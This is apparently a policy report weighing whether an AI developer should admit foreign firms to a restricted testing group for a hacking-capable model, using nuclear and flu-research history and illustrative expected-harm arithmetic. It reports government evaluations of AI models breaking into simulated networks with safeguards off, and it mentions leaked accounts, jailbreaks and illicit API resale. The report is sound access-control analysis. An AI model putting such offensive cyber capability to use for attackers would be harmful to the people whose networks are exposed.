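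Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952. The McMahon Act may not have caused this, because British officials had started planning to produce plutonium in September 1945, almost a year before the Act. They also wanted the bomb for reasons that American sharing might not have removed. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, warned in 1941 against leaving Britain at the mercy of another country, however friendly. When ministers secretly approved the weapons programme in January 1947, Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly.

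The Act probably still decided the matter. When Churchill returned to power in 1951, he wondered whether Britain needed to make bombs or only to know how. Cherwell persuaded him not to depend on the United States. If the United States had shared reliably for the previous five years, Cherwell would have had a harder case to make. A Japanese bank choosing between Mythos and a local substitute has a similar problem, although it can change supplier in weeks.

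Exclusion also made joint defence harder. American bombers had been stationed in Britain since 1948 and might one day carry atomic weapons, which made the country a likely target. But British officials did not know the American air plan, so they could do little to prepare for a war involving those bombers. An ally faces a milder version of this problem if it runs the same power-grid software as the United States but doesn't know what the newest AI models can do to it.

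Sharing resumed only after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 and American leaders began to fear that they were falling behind. The American and British governments signed an agreement to exchange defence information on 3 July 1958. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement* attributes it to "years of discussions" and the progress of both countries' programmes. Congress changed the law that year to allow closer cooperation on weapon design, but only with an ally that had already made substantial progress on its own. Britain therefore regained access partly by building its own weapon, which the law had previously made harder.

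Supporters and opponents of foreign membership can both use this history. The United States admitted British scientists to the Manhattan Project, and Fuchs, who came with them, spied for the Soviet Union from the centre of the project. Excluding Britain afterwards did not recover the secrets he had passed on, and it left an ally to repeat expensive work for years. An AI developer that wants to avoid both results could let an ally's staff test the model without giving them access to the research behind it. The Manhattan Project could not do this, because the British had come to help design the bomb.

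### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge designs

Uranium enrichment offers a closer comparison with AI, because countries can share the product without sharing the machine that makes it. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the outside. The gas nearer the middle contains slightly more uranium-235, and operators pass it through many machines in turn to raise the proportion. Most power stations need uranium with about 3% to 5% uranium-235 and bombs usually need around 90%, but the same kind of machine can produce both.

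In March 1970, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo, agreeing to develop centrifuges together. They worked through a company, Urenco, which had a plant in the Dutch town of Almelo. In May 1972, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had just completed a doctorate in Belgium, took a job at FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that was a subcontractor for Urenco's Dutch partner.

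Khan's job was to help strengthen the centrifuge's metal parts. According to a chronology from the Carnegie Endowment (2005), he visited the Almelo plant within a week of starting work. He had no clearance for it, but his employers allowed this visit and many later ones. Dutch intelligence soon began watching him because he asked for technical information unrelated to his projects. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and became a leading figure in its enrichment programme.

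*Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* (Kernenergie in Nederland, 2005) reports that the Dutch government's investigators could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or given it to a foreign power, though they found it plausible that Pakistan had obtained material through him. The version they gave parliament left out an important part. In January 2005 a Dutch radio programme revealed that a secret 1979 report had concluded that Khan could have gathered everything FDO knew about centrifuges, including a machine that was very advanced at the time. People had previously assumed that he took outdated designs (Kernenergie in Nederland, 2005).

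Urenco's other owners learned of the problem late. Hansard (1979), the record of the British parliament, shows that a joint committee of the three governments discussed it in June 1979. The following January, an MP asked why the Dutch had waited four years to tell Britain. Margaret Thatcher replied only that a confidential Dutch report had examined how well officials understood what Khan was doing (Hansard, 1980). An AI developer should require its members and suppliers to report suspicions quickly, even before they can prove a leak, so that it can close an account while there is still something to protect.

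The designs, which dated from the 1970s, spread far beyond Pakistan and were still a source of dangerous technology almost thirty years later. In February 2004, Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran between 1986 and 1993. The Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* reported that international inspectors had by then found a large enrichment programme in Iran based on Urenco's designs, and equipment in Libya that clearly came from the same source.

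A stolen AI model would probably lose its value sooner than the centrifuge designs did, since better models replace it within months. But a thief can copy the files for almost nothing, while Pakistan had to build factories and buy special parts before it could use Khan's knowledge. A stolen model could therefore reach more countries in its first month than the centrifuge designs did in twenty years.

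Khan's case is most useful to a testing group as a warning about subcontractors. He worked for a supplier rather than a customer, and the unauthorised users of Mythos Preview also got in through a contractor. His nationality deserves some weight too. He had a strong motive, because India tested a nuclear device in May 1974 and his home country badly wanted what he knew. But his lack of clearance for Almelo already amounted to a nationality rule, and his employers ignored it.

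### Sealed centrifuges and hosted models

The enrichment industry later separated the right to use a centrifuge from the knowledge of how to make one. In July 2005, the three Urenco governments and France signed the *Treaty of Cardiff* (2005). It took effect a year later and let the French nuclear company Areva buy half of the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), to which Urenco had transferred its centrifuge know-how. ETC owns the secret designs and makes the machines, and its two parent companies run them in their own plants (Carnegie Endowment, 2013).

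Nuclear experts call the strictest form of such a sale a "black box". The customer receives sealed machines, feeds uranium gas in and takes enriched uranium out, but may not open them or learn how they work. ETC's arrangement with France is not a pure example, because Areva became a part-owner of the company that holds the designs. The legal division between making and using centrifuges is also easier to confirm than how suppliers physically seal them.

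Hosted access to an AI model follows the same idea. The table compares it with a sealed centrifuge.

| Question | Sealed centrifuge | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Where does it run? | In the customer's plant | On servers that the developer or a cloud provider controls |
| How can the supplier stop its use? | Mainly by refusing parts and service | By closing the account |
| Could the customer copy it? | Not from the uranium, but perhaps by opening a machine | Partly, by training another model on its answers |
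| What does the customer keep? | Uranium, which inspectors can weigh and test | Text and code, which are easy to hide and copy |

A supplier that hosts an AI model keeps more control over it than a centrifuge supplier keeps over its machines. A government that seized an enrichment plant could have its engineers take a centrifuge apart, but one that seized the offices of a bank using a hosted model would not find the model there. The centrifuge supplier has the advantage with the output, because enriched uranium does not reveal the centrifuge's design and, unlike a model's output, cannot be sent electronically.

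Neither arrangement prevents misuse by itself. An operator could reconnect sealed centrifuges to make uranium for bombs, which is why countries also rely on treaties and inspectors. According to the British government's text of the Cardiff treaty, Areva intended to use the process for purposes other than making weapons-grade uranium (UK government). Even founding members may later want to change the permitted purpose. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (July 2026) reported one such request. An AI developer can watch for a change of purpose in a member's prompts, which is quicker than waiting for an inspection, but it has no neutral inspector to confirm what it sees.

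An encrypted model on a member's own computers would be a closer equivalent of a sealed centrifuge. This might suit the Australian grid operator whose regulator objects to an American company storing records of the operator's weaknesses. But it would put the model's files in a foreign building, where skilled engineers could spend months attacking the encryption, and the developer would see less of what the member did. For most foreign firms, hosted access with local storage of records seems a better compromise.

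### The bird flu papers

In 2011, the US government tried to set up something similar to a testing group for biology. It concerned H5N1, a strain of bird flu that first infected people in 1997. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, but the virus seldom passed from one person to another. Gottron and Shea (2013), in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, describe how Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets in separate cages. Researchers often use ferrets to study human flu because the disease affects ferrets and people in similar ways.

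The American government had paid for both projects. Health officials could use the results to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses and choose strains for vaccines, but someone else might use them to start a pandemic.

Fouchier submitted his paper to the American journal *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature* in Britain. That autumn the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, reviewed both. It unanimously recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let readers repeat the experiments. On 20 December 2011, the government passed this advice to the authors and editors, who were free to ignore it. The government also promised to set up secure access to the full details for people with a legitimate need, according to the official statements in the National Academies'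 *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

The plan posed the same problems as a testing group. Somebody had to decide who qualified, check applicants in many countries, send them the details securely and stop them from passing the details on. On 16 and 17 February 2012, the WHO brought together 22 people, including the researchers and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating, to discuss this in Geneva. They concluded that nobody could create such a system as quickly as health officials needed the results.

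They also doubted that it would keep the secret. The researchers had used familiar methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out what was missing. Some information was already out, because Fouchier had presented his results at a scientific meeting in September 2011, before the board made its recommendation (Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*).

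### How export law defeated the sharing plan

Export control law was the most awkward obstacle. It normally exempts basic research, but only if the scientists share their results openly. Fouchier and Kawaoka lost that exemption when they agreed to limit who could read their papers. They then needed permission to show the details to foreign colleagues, the people the plan was supposed to help. WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) reports that the NSABB needed special American and Dutch licences before foreign experts could read the revised papers at its meeting. The experts received paper copies and had to return them.

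Michael Imperiale, a member of the board, said officials had told the board that the details could not be shared with only some people. A law meant to keep dangerous information from spreading prevented it, which left a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 and reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further changes. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, after the Dutch government allowed its export.

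Legal trouble was only part of the reason. The majority now thought the papers would not directly help anyone make a virus that was both deadly and airborne, and could improve the search for dangerous strains. It also feared that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States appeared to hide useful health information. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data could be misused in the near term. They also doubted the benefits, because the monitoring system was too slow to detect a highly contagious strain before it spread.

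A list of dangerous mutations helps little if nobody is testing enough birds for them. Similarly, open-source maintainers who already have more flaw reports than they can handle gain little from receiving more.

Part of the dispute came from a misunderstanding. The ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air did not die, but some board members had not understood this from the first version of his paper. The press and public believed until March that the airborne virus was as lethal as the wild one, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. Outsiders could not correct the mistake while the paper remained secret. Developers that describe a model's dangers but withhold the evidence, as Anthropic did with much of what METR saw, risk misleading people in the same way, even when they are honest.

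AI developers have overcome much of what stopped the flu plan. Anthropic owned its model, ran it on servers where it could identify users, and chose the first members itself, so it could launch Project Glasswing without asking an international meeting to agree on the rules. Nobody could control the use of a scientific paper this way, because a reader who understood the method no longer needed the paper. Anthropic's approach is faster, but it leaves one company making the decisions the WHO meeting thought governments should settle together.

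The legal lesson applies better to AI. Security researchers already have an export exemption for reporting flaws, but foreign evaluators who study restricted AI models have no equally clear exemption. If officials want allies to test these models, they should write one before the next emergency. Similarly, in 2012 both the majority and the dissenters on the NSABB called for a secure way to share sensitive results with people who needed them.

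### What Indonesia wanted for its flu samples

Developers and their governments usually decide what to share, but they sometimes need something from other countries in return. The WHO runs a network of laboratories that collects flu viruses from around the world, tracks how they change and helps companies make vaccines. In December 2006, Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples because it thought the resulting vaccines went mainly to other countries (SIPRI). Indonesia had recorded more human cases and deaths than any other country, so the missing samples left a serious gap in the network's collection.

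Indonesia objected that the WHO passed its virus samples to drug companies, which patented vaccines that Indonesia could not buy. Irwin adds that the government expected rich countries to sell the vaccines back at prices it considered unaffordable. It demanded a say over how others used its viruses and sought better terms elsewhere. Fidler (2007) describes its attempt to have a drug company use the samples to make a vaccine for Indonesia.

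The refusal was risky for Indonesians too. David Heymann of the WHO warned that if manufacturers never received the country's strains, vaccines might not match them and the whole world would be less safe (quoted in WATTAgNet's *Indonesia criticised for not sharing H5N1 samples*). But the refusal got other governments to negotiate. Talks ended in April 2011, and the following month the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which treats sharing viruses and sharing the benefits as equally important. Vaccine makers that receive samples through the network now sign contracts promising something in return, such as reserving part of their pandemic vaccine for the WHO. The title of one academic study, *The 2011 Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*, includes the question of whether the deal secured global health or missed an opportunity.

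The framework was only months old when the ferret experiments became public. The researchers had received their viruses through the WHO's earlier network, and the WHO warned in December 2011 that such research must not undermine the new framework. If the United States had withheld the results, some countries might again have stopped sending samples. This risk was one reason the Geneva meeting rejected the plan for limited access.

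A country would need similar bargaining power to get the same kind of deal from an AI developer. The Netherlands has some, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories depend on. A country that can offer only a few more banks to test Anthropic's models has much less, since Anthropic can find other banks. The flu negotiations took about four years, and Anthropic expected rivals to match Mythos within a year, so even a country with strong bargaining power might get a deal too late.

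Indonesia asked for vaccines, which protect people without teaching them how to make a dangerous virus. Foreign governments could similarly let AI developers test their power grids or hospital software in return for early warnings, help with repairs and a share of the patches. Direct access to the models would go only to the few firms that need it. This arrangement would give countries a reason to cooperate while adding little to the risk of leaks.

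### The four cases compared

The table treats Indonesia separately from the dispute over the ferret experiments, because the two concern different kinds of sharing.

| Case | What partners shared, and with whom | What leaked | What exclusion cost | How good the comparison with AI is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1943–58 | US bomb research, with British scientists | Bomb designs, through Fuchs and some Americans | Britain repeated the work, and the allies could not plan fully together | Good for evaluators who see a developer's research, poor for firms that only use a hosted model |
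| Urenco, from 1970 | Centrifuge technology, among three governments and their contractors, and later with France | Designs that probably reached Pakistan through Khan, and later Iran and Libya | Pakistan lost time but still obtained the technology | Good for contractors and for separating use from design, weaker for outputs, which are easy to copy |
| H5N1 papers, 2011–12 | Full results, with reviewers and, under the failed plan, approved scientists abroad | No known leak from the reviewers, though Fouchier had already presented his results | Months of delay and a threat to cooperation on flu | Good for legal obstacles and vetting, weak for technical control, since nobody can host a paper |
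| Flu samples, 2006–11 | Viruses from many countries, with WHO laboratories and vaccine makers | No secret was at stake | Indonesia could not afford the vaccines, and the world lost its samples | Fair for bargaining over benefits, poor for access to dangerous tools |

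## How to weigh wider testing against leakage

A developer can use the rule of admitting a foreign firm when its testing averts more harm than its membership adds through leakage. Nobody has measured either harm well, so the probabilities and amounts of money below are illustrative unless they come from a named source. Even invented numbers can help identify which facts would change a decision.

### The two sides of the rule

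The harm a member averts in a year depends on how many flaws it repairs, how likely attackers were to use each one, and how much damage an attack would have done. The count excludes flaws that would have been fixed anyway, such as those a supplier was about to patch. A firm that finds flaws but cannot repair them averts very little harm.

The harm a member adds is the extra chance of a leak multiplied by the damage the leak would do. A leak does less damage if attackers already have something as good.

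Suppose a foreign bank would repair 200 extra flaws a year if it joined the testing group. If attackers would have used 1% of those flaws, at a cost of $5 million each time, membership prevents $10 million of harm. If the bank also has a 1% chance of a leak that does $100 million of damage, membership adds $1 million of expected harm. The expected benefit is larger, so the developer should admit the bank.

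The answer changes if there is a safer way to get most of the benefit. A security company already in the group might find 95% of the same flaws by scanning the bank's code, with hardly any extra risk. Admitting the bank as well would then avert only another $0.5 million of expected harm, while still adding $1 million. A developer should compare several kinds of access and choose the one whose expected benefit most exceeds its expected harm.

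The decision also depends on whose harm counts. If damage in Melbourne counts as much as damage in Ohio, the Australian grid operator has a strong case for admission. An official who counts only American losses would give it no credit for repairing equipment that serves only Australians, so even a tiny risk of leakage would be a reason to refuse. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to admit the operator.

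The rule covers security only. It leaves out fairness to smaller competitors and trust between governments, which could settle a close case.

### Group size and the chance of a leak

If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, a group of 50 has a 39.5% chance of at least one leak (1 − 0.99^50), and a group of 200 has an 86.6% chance. At the rates of 0.08% to 0.3% estimated from Microsoft's program, a group of 200 would have a 15% to 45% chance of at least one leak.

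Now a riskier firm applies, with a 5% chance of leaking each year. If one leak does all the damage, this firm makes a difference only in years when nobody else leaks. In the 50-member group, the chance of such a year is 60.5%, so the firm adds 5% of that, or about 3.0 percentage points, to the group's risk. In the 200-member group, the chance is 13.4%, so the firm adds about 0.67 points.

If each leak does its own damage, the expected damage from admitting the firm doesn't shrink as the group grows, because the firm adds an average of 0.05 leaks a year regardless of group size. The table assumes $100 million of damage, either once or for every leak.

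| | 50 members | 200 members |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one leak in a year | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| Average number of leaks in a year | 0.5 | 2 |
| Expected harm from the new firm if one leak does all the damage | $3.0 million | $0.67 million |
| Expected harm from the new firm if each leak does its own damage | $5 million | $5 million |

Because of the discount, each newcomer looks safer the more careless the existing members are, so a developer that considers applicants one at a time could keep admitting them indefinitely. Growing from 50 members to 200, roughly the size of Glasswing's expansion in June, raises the chance of a leak by 47 percentage points, although the last firm to join adds only about 0.14 of a point. A developer should judge an expansion of this size as a single decision.

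When someone posts a jailbreak online, that first leak does nearly all the damage, because anyone can then copy it. The same is true if a thief publishes the model's files, though members who use a hosted model never receive those. It is also true of a flaw in widely used software if many members know about it and the leak is public.

Most other leaks each add separate damage. A Danish hospital group and a Brazilian electricity company would leak different weaknesses. Once a developer has closed a stolen account, a later theft starts the damage again. Even the same secret can do harm twice if it reaches two governments that don't share with each other. A developer should therefore assume that the discount does not apply to most foreign members with hosted access.

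### Leaks with a common cause

Real leaks are not independent. Members share contractors, cloud providers and software, and some of them answer to the same government.

In an extreme case, all 200 members log in through one service, and leaks can happen only if someone breaks into it. If the chance of a break-in is 1% a year, each member still has a 1% chance of leaking, but the chance of at least one leak is 1%, instead of the 86.6% it would be if members leaked independently. The average is still two leaks a year, because all 200 members leak together in one year out of a hundred. If about half of each member's risk came from the shared service and half from its own mistakes, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%.

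Leaks with a common cause tend to happen together. If the first leak does all the damage, this makes the group safer than a calculation that treats leaks as independent suggests. If each leak adds its own damage, the average harm stays the same, but it comes all at once. Security teams that could deal with two leaks a year might not cope with 200 in a week, so the average would understate the danger.

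Home-state compulsion, like the shared login service, can expose several firms at once. If a developer admits five security firms from one country, a single government order could reach all of them. Each firm after the first adds little risk if they all know the same flaws, but more if they know different ones. Choosing the five firms from five countries that can compel disclosure makes it more likely that at least one government learns about some of the flaws, but less likely that any single government learns about all of them.

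### How the head start changes the calculation

Leaked access to a restricted model does most damage while outsiders have nothing comparable. Suppose a stolen login causes $10 million of damage a month until outsiders catch up, and nobody notices the theft before then. On average the leak comes halfway through this head start, so the expected harm is the chance of a leak during the head start, times half the head start's length in months, times $10 million. Halving the head start cuts the expected harm to a quarter, because it halves both the chance of a leak and the average time the thief has to benefit.

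| Head start | Chance of a leak in that time, at 1% a year | Expected harm from leaked access |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1% | $0.6 million |
| 7 months | 0.58% | $0.2 million |
| 4 months | 0.33% | $0.07 million |

A shorter head start also reduces the benefit of membership, but only proportionally if the firm repairs flaws at a steady rate and could use another model afterwards. A short head start is therefore a reason to admit more firms, provided the developer admits them quickly. ENISA waited about three months for Mythos 5, so a four-month head start would have left it about one month to use the model.

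Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare restricted access to a quarantine, which buys time without curing anything. They use the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a dangerous ability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely available. They think defenders will waste this time unless someone also decides who needs help first, turns models into tools a hospital or water utility can operate, and sends engineers to install them.

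The calculation works less well for unpatched flaws. A stolen plan of a bank's network stays useful until the bank changes the network, even if every attacker has a model as good as Mythos.

### Where the head start stands

In June 2026, Anthropic forecast that rivals would develop comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that other developers might release such models without safeguards against misuse.

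An open-weight model comparable to Claude Mythos 5 at hacking arrived slightly earlier than expected. In November, the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can now download, run and modify. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three simulated company networks with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on the easiest network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither could break into the hardest network, Zero Energy. Kimi did not refuse any task, and each successful attack cost about $42.

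Ten attempts are too few to say which model is better, and no human defenders were trying to stop either of them. The tests also measured attacks on networks, whereas most Glasswing members look for unknown flaws in their own code, and Kimi might be further behind at finding such flaws. Still, for attacks on weakly defended networks, Mythos 5's head start over freely available models was about five months.

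Other estimates of the usual gap are similar. AISI put it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Barry reaches nearly the same figure using a different leading open model, GLM-5.3. Ee and Kraprayoon used about eight months in June.

These estimates cover models anyone can download. The head start over a particular government may be shorter, because a government can use models it has not published. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the American think tank CSIS, says most assessments suggest that China either already has models with these abilities or will have them in slightly less than a year.

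The leading developers have meanwhile moved ahead again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their cybersecurity safeguards off, broke into the hardest network in every completed run. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the newer model typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network again had no human defenders, and a mistake in its set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models to reach the level of today's best closed ones in 2027. Mythos 5 has lost much of its lead, but leaked access to a stronger model could still give attackers several months with capabilities that no downloadable model has. A developer therefore has to estimate the head start separately for each model.

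Attackers are already using the AI tools they can get. In November, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency attributed the attacks' low cost to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". None of the exploited weaknesses was new, and ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

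A leaked Mythos login would add little to common crime of this kind, because criminals already have tools that are good enough. But the mention of resellers shows that people will pay for hosted models they are not supposed to have access to. Testing-group accounts with loosened safeguards would presumably sell for more.

The NCSC's findings do not settle how much damage a leaked zero-day would do. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that when the agency's chief warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents earlier in November, experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the number of flaws AI was finding. Attackers may not have needed new flaws while so many old ones still worked.

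### What probation can reveal

Staged access lets a developer watch how a firm behaves before giving it more access. How much the developer learns depends on how likely it is to catch a firm that misbehaves.

If 20 of 1,000 applicants are compromised, meaning that they work for a hostile government or have an intruder in their systems, the chance that any one applicant is compromised is 2%. If probation catches half of the 20, 10 remain among the 990 firms with a clean record, and the chance for each of those firms falls to about 1.0%. If probation catches only a tenth, 18 remain among 998 firms, and the chance is still about 1.8%.

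The developer should also investigate a flagged firm before expelling it, because the firm may be honest. If monitoring catches half of the compromised firms but wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones, it flags about 10 compromised firms and 20 honest ones. A flagged firm is then twice as likely to be honest as compromised.

Probation also delays the benefits of full access. Suppose 2% of applicants are compromised and each of those would do $100 million of damage with full access. Probation is then worth $1 million per applicant if it has a 50% chance of catching a compromised firm, and $0.2 million if it has a 10% chance. If full access would avert $0.5 million more harm each month than probationary access, a three-month probation loses $1.5 million of benefit and is not worthwhile in either case. If the damage would be $1 billion, probation is worth $10 million or $2 million, so the developer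 should insist on it even with weak monitoring.

Monitoring members during probation can help catch some problems, such as careless handling of passwords. A developer can check that only approved people are using an account, and it can plant a fictitious flaw in each member's reports and see whether anyone tries to exploit it. But probation is a poor test of whether a firm will later leak information under orders from its government, because a firm that intends to keep its promises would behave well until promotion and might receive such an order a year later. A patient spy would also behave well until promotion.

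Firms do not have to start in the lowest of Anthropic's present tiers, so the tiers do not serve as a probation period. To make them one, Anthropic would have to consider a member's record when deciding whether to move it to a higher tier.

### Differential access

A year before Glasswing, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed a way to choose members. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* calls it "differential access", which means shaping who can use a model so that defenders gain more than attackers. Developers would promote wide use of models with low-risk abilities, manage access to models with medium-risk abilities, and deny the most dangerous models to everyone except selected defenders. The choice among these approaches depends on what the model can do and on the defender's capability and role.

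The proposal and the decision rule mostly agree. A capable defender is more likely to repair what it finds and less likely to leak, and a defender with an important role prevents more damage. Ee and Kraprayoon, who worked on the proposal, note that it described a small coalition of developers and "keystone defenders" such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all three of which later joined Glasswing.

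Ranking defenders by skill and importance can also give a different result from the decision rule, which counts only the extra benefit of admitting a firm. A famous software company may rank highly yet gain little from joining because it already has a comparable model. A mediocre hospital supplier might add more if nobody else can test its code. The decision rule also requires a developer to state how much harm a leak would do, which depends partly on the firm's government and its position as a competitor. The ranking doesn't account for either of these factors.

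Differential access corrects a weakness in the rule, though. Someone applying the rule might treat a firm's ability to use a model as fixed and reject a poorly staffed foreign utility because it would repair too little. Ee and Kraprayoon would treat the poor staffing as a reason to provide engineers and money. They argue that such help should extend to allies, and point out that many important parts of the world's digital infrastructure are outside the United States. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, add that company programmes are too limited in scope and that the US government should lead their expansion.

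### Lessons from publishing dangerous research

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined the related question of whether publishing research that could help attackers causes more harm than it prevents. Their answer depends on whether attackers and defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, and whether a good defence exists that can spread quickly and cheaply.

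Sharing knowledge of software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, because a maker can usually write a patch within weeks and send it to millions of computers. Sharing knowledge of centrifuges helps attackers more, because a blueprint for enriching uranium does not help anyone build a better bunker. Many kinds of AI misuse fall in between, since they exploit habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone.

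The same differences affect how much harm a leak from a testing group would do. A browser's maker can quickly release a patch for a leaked flaw, but attackers may be able to exploit a leaked weakness for much longer if it is in equipment that a power company replaces every thirty years.

Shevlane and Dafoe also describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who gain most from a disclosure because they are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. A finished exploit could help someone with almost no skill, whereas notes on how a developer trained its model would help only a well-equipped laboratory. A leak to a criminal gang could therefore add more harm than a leak to an intelligence service that has its own model, although the service may still want a particular member's secrets.

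Shevlane and Dafoe give a reason to question the use of the head start. Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore that possibility and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise everyone can use everyone else as an excuse. If Anthropic admitted a risky firm because OpenAI would probably do so, and OpenAI reasoned the same way, both would lower their standards for no good reason.

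The objection is weaker for events that no developer can reverse. Kimi K3.1 Pro is already on people's computers, and Anthropic cannot undo that by excluding a foreign bank, so it is reasonable to lower the estimated harm of a Mythos 5 leak. Forecasts about 2027 deserve less weight, especially when the applicant trains models itself, because a member that learns from a restricted model could help end the head start sooner.

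### Three foreign applicants

A developer has four main options for each applicant. It can admit the firm fully, which lets the firm use the model for penetration testing and exploit development. It can offer a lower tier that allows defensive work only. It can test the firm's systems itself or through a trusted contractor, then hand over the results. The 2025 IAPS proposal includes a scheme like this for the most dangerous models. Finally, the developer can share only findings, such as warnings and finished patches. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) mentions an example of sharing information without access. In May, Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that watches for risks to the financial system.

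The table gives illustrative amounts in millions of dollars a year. Each cell shows the harm averted minus the expected harm from leakage, followed by the result.

| Applicant | Full admission | Lower tier | Testing on its behalf | Findings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied infrastructure operator | 10 − 1 = 9 | 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 | 6 − 0.2 = 5.8 | 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 |
| Foreign competitor of the developer | 8 − 10 = −2 | 6 − 8 = −2 | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 | 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 |
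| Security firm subject to home-state compulsion | 12 − 100 = −88 | 8 − 75 = −67 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 |

The allied operator, which runs an Australian grid, could leak little beyond the weaknesses of its own network. The table uses an assumed 1% chance of a leak that does $100 million of damage. Full admission comes out ahead because the operator's five testers can attack the grid in ways that a defensive tier does not allow.

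The higher tier has only a small advantage over the lower tier. The lower tier would be the better choice if it averted $9.6 million of harm instead of $8 million. The operator should therefore have to name the tests it cannot do in the lower tier, as Anthropic already requires for its highest tier. If the operator's regulator forbids the developer's record-keeping and local storage is not possible, only the findings are left, and most of the benefit is lost.

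**The foreign competitor.** Suppose a French company makes widely used business software and also trains large AI models. The main danger is distillation, which has a 5% chance of happening and would cause $200 million of damage, according to the table. A lower tier would hardly reduce this risk, because Anthropic's tiers change the safeguards but not the model. The company could still collect many answers to train its own model on.

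Having a group member test a foreign company's code gives the best result, but the company would be unwise to show its source code to a rival. An independent security firm already in the group could do the testing. It would report the flaws and suggested patches to the company and withhold the model's other answers.

The $200 million should reflect the risk that another dangerous model appears sooner or with weaker safeguards, not the developer's lost sales. A developer has an obvious motive to exaggerate that risk. The estimate also depends on what the company could use instead. If it can already download a model about as good as the restricted one, the damage might fall to $50 million. Full admission would then score 8 − 2.5 = 5.5, ahead of the other options. A developer could reasonably give a competitor a model that open models have matched while withholding its newest.

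A Chinese security company could prevent more harm than either of the other two firms, because it examines software that many organisations use. For the same reason, its findings would be valuable to a government that attacks foreign networks. The table is based on an assumed 50% chance that officials demand the findings, and an assumed $200 million of damage if they do.

No plausible adjustment makes full admission better than sharing only the findings. Either the chance of a demand would have to fall below about 4.5%, or the damage would have to fall below about $18 million. The damage could fall that far for some findings if China already has a comparable model and would discover the same flaws, but probably not for all of them. Admitting the firm at a lower tier fails too, because confirming that a flaw is real helps attackers as well as defenders. Probation cannot help, because the firm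 may behave perfectly until the demand comes.

Testing the firm's products on its behalf has a small positive value, but under China's 2021 rule the firm would have to report any flaw in them, perhaps before it had a fix. Sharing finished patches is slightly better and much simpler. The firm can protect its customers, and officials who question it learn little beyond what they could work out from the patch.
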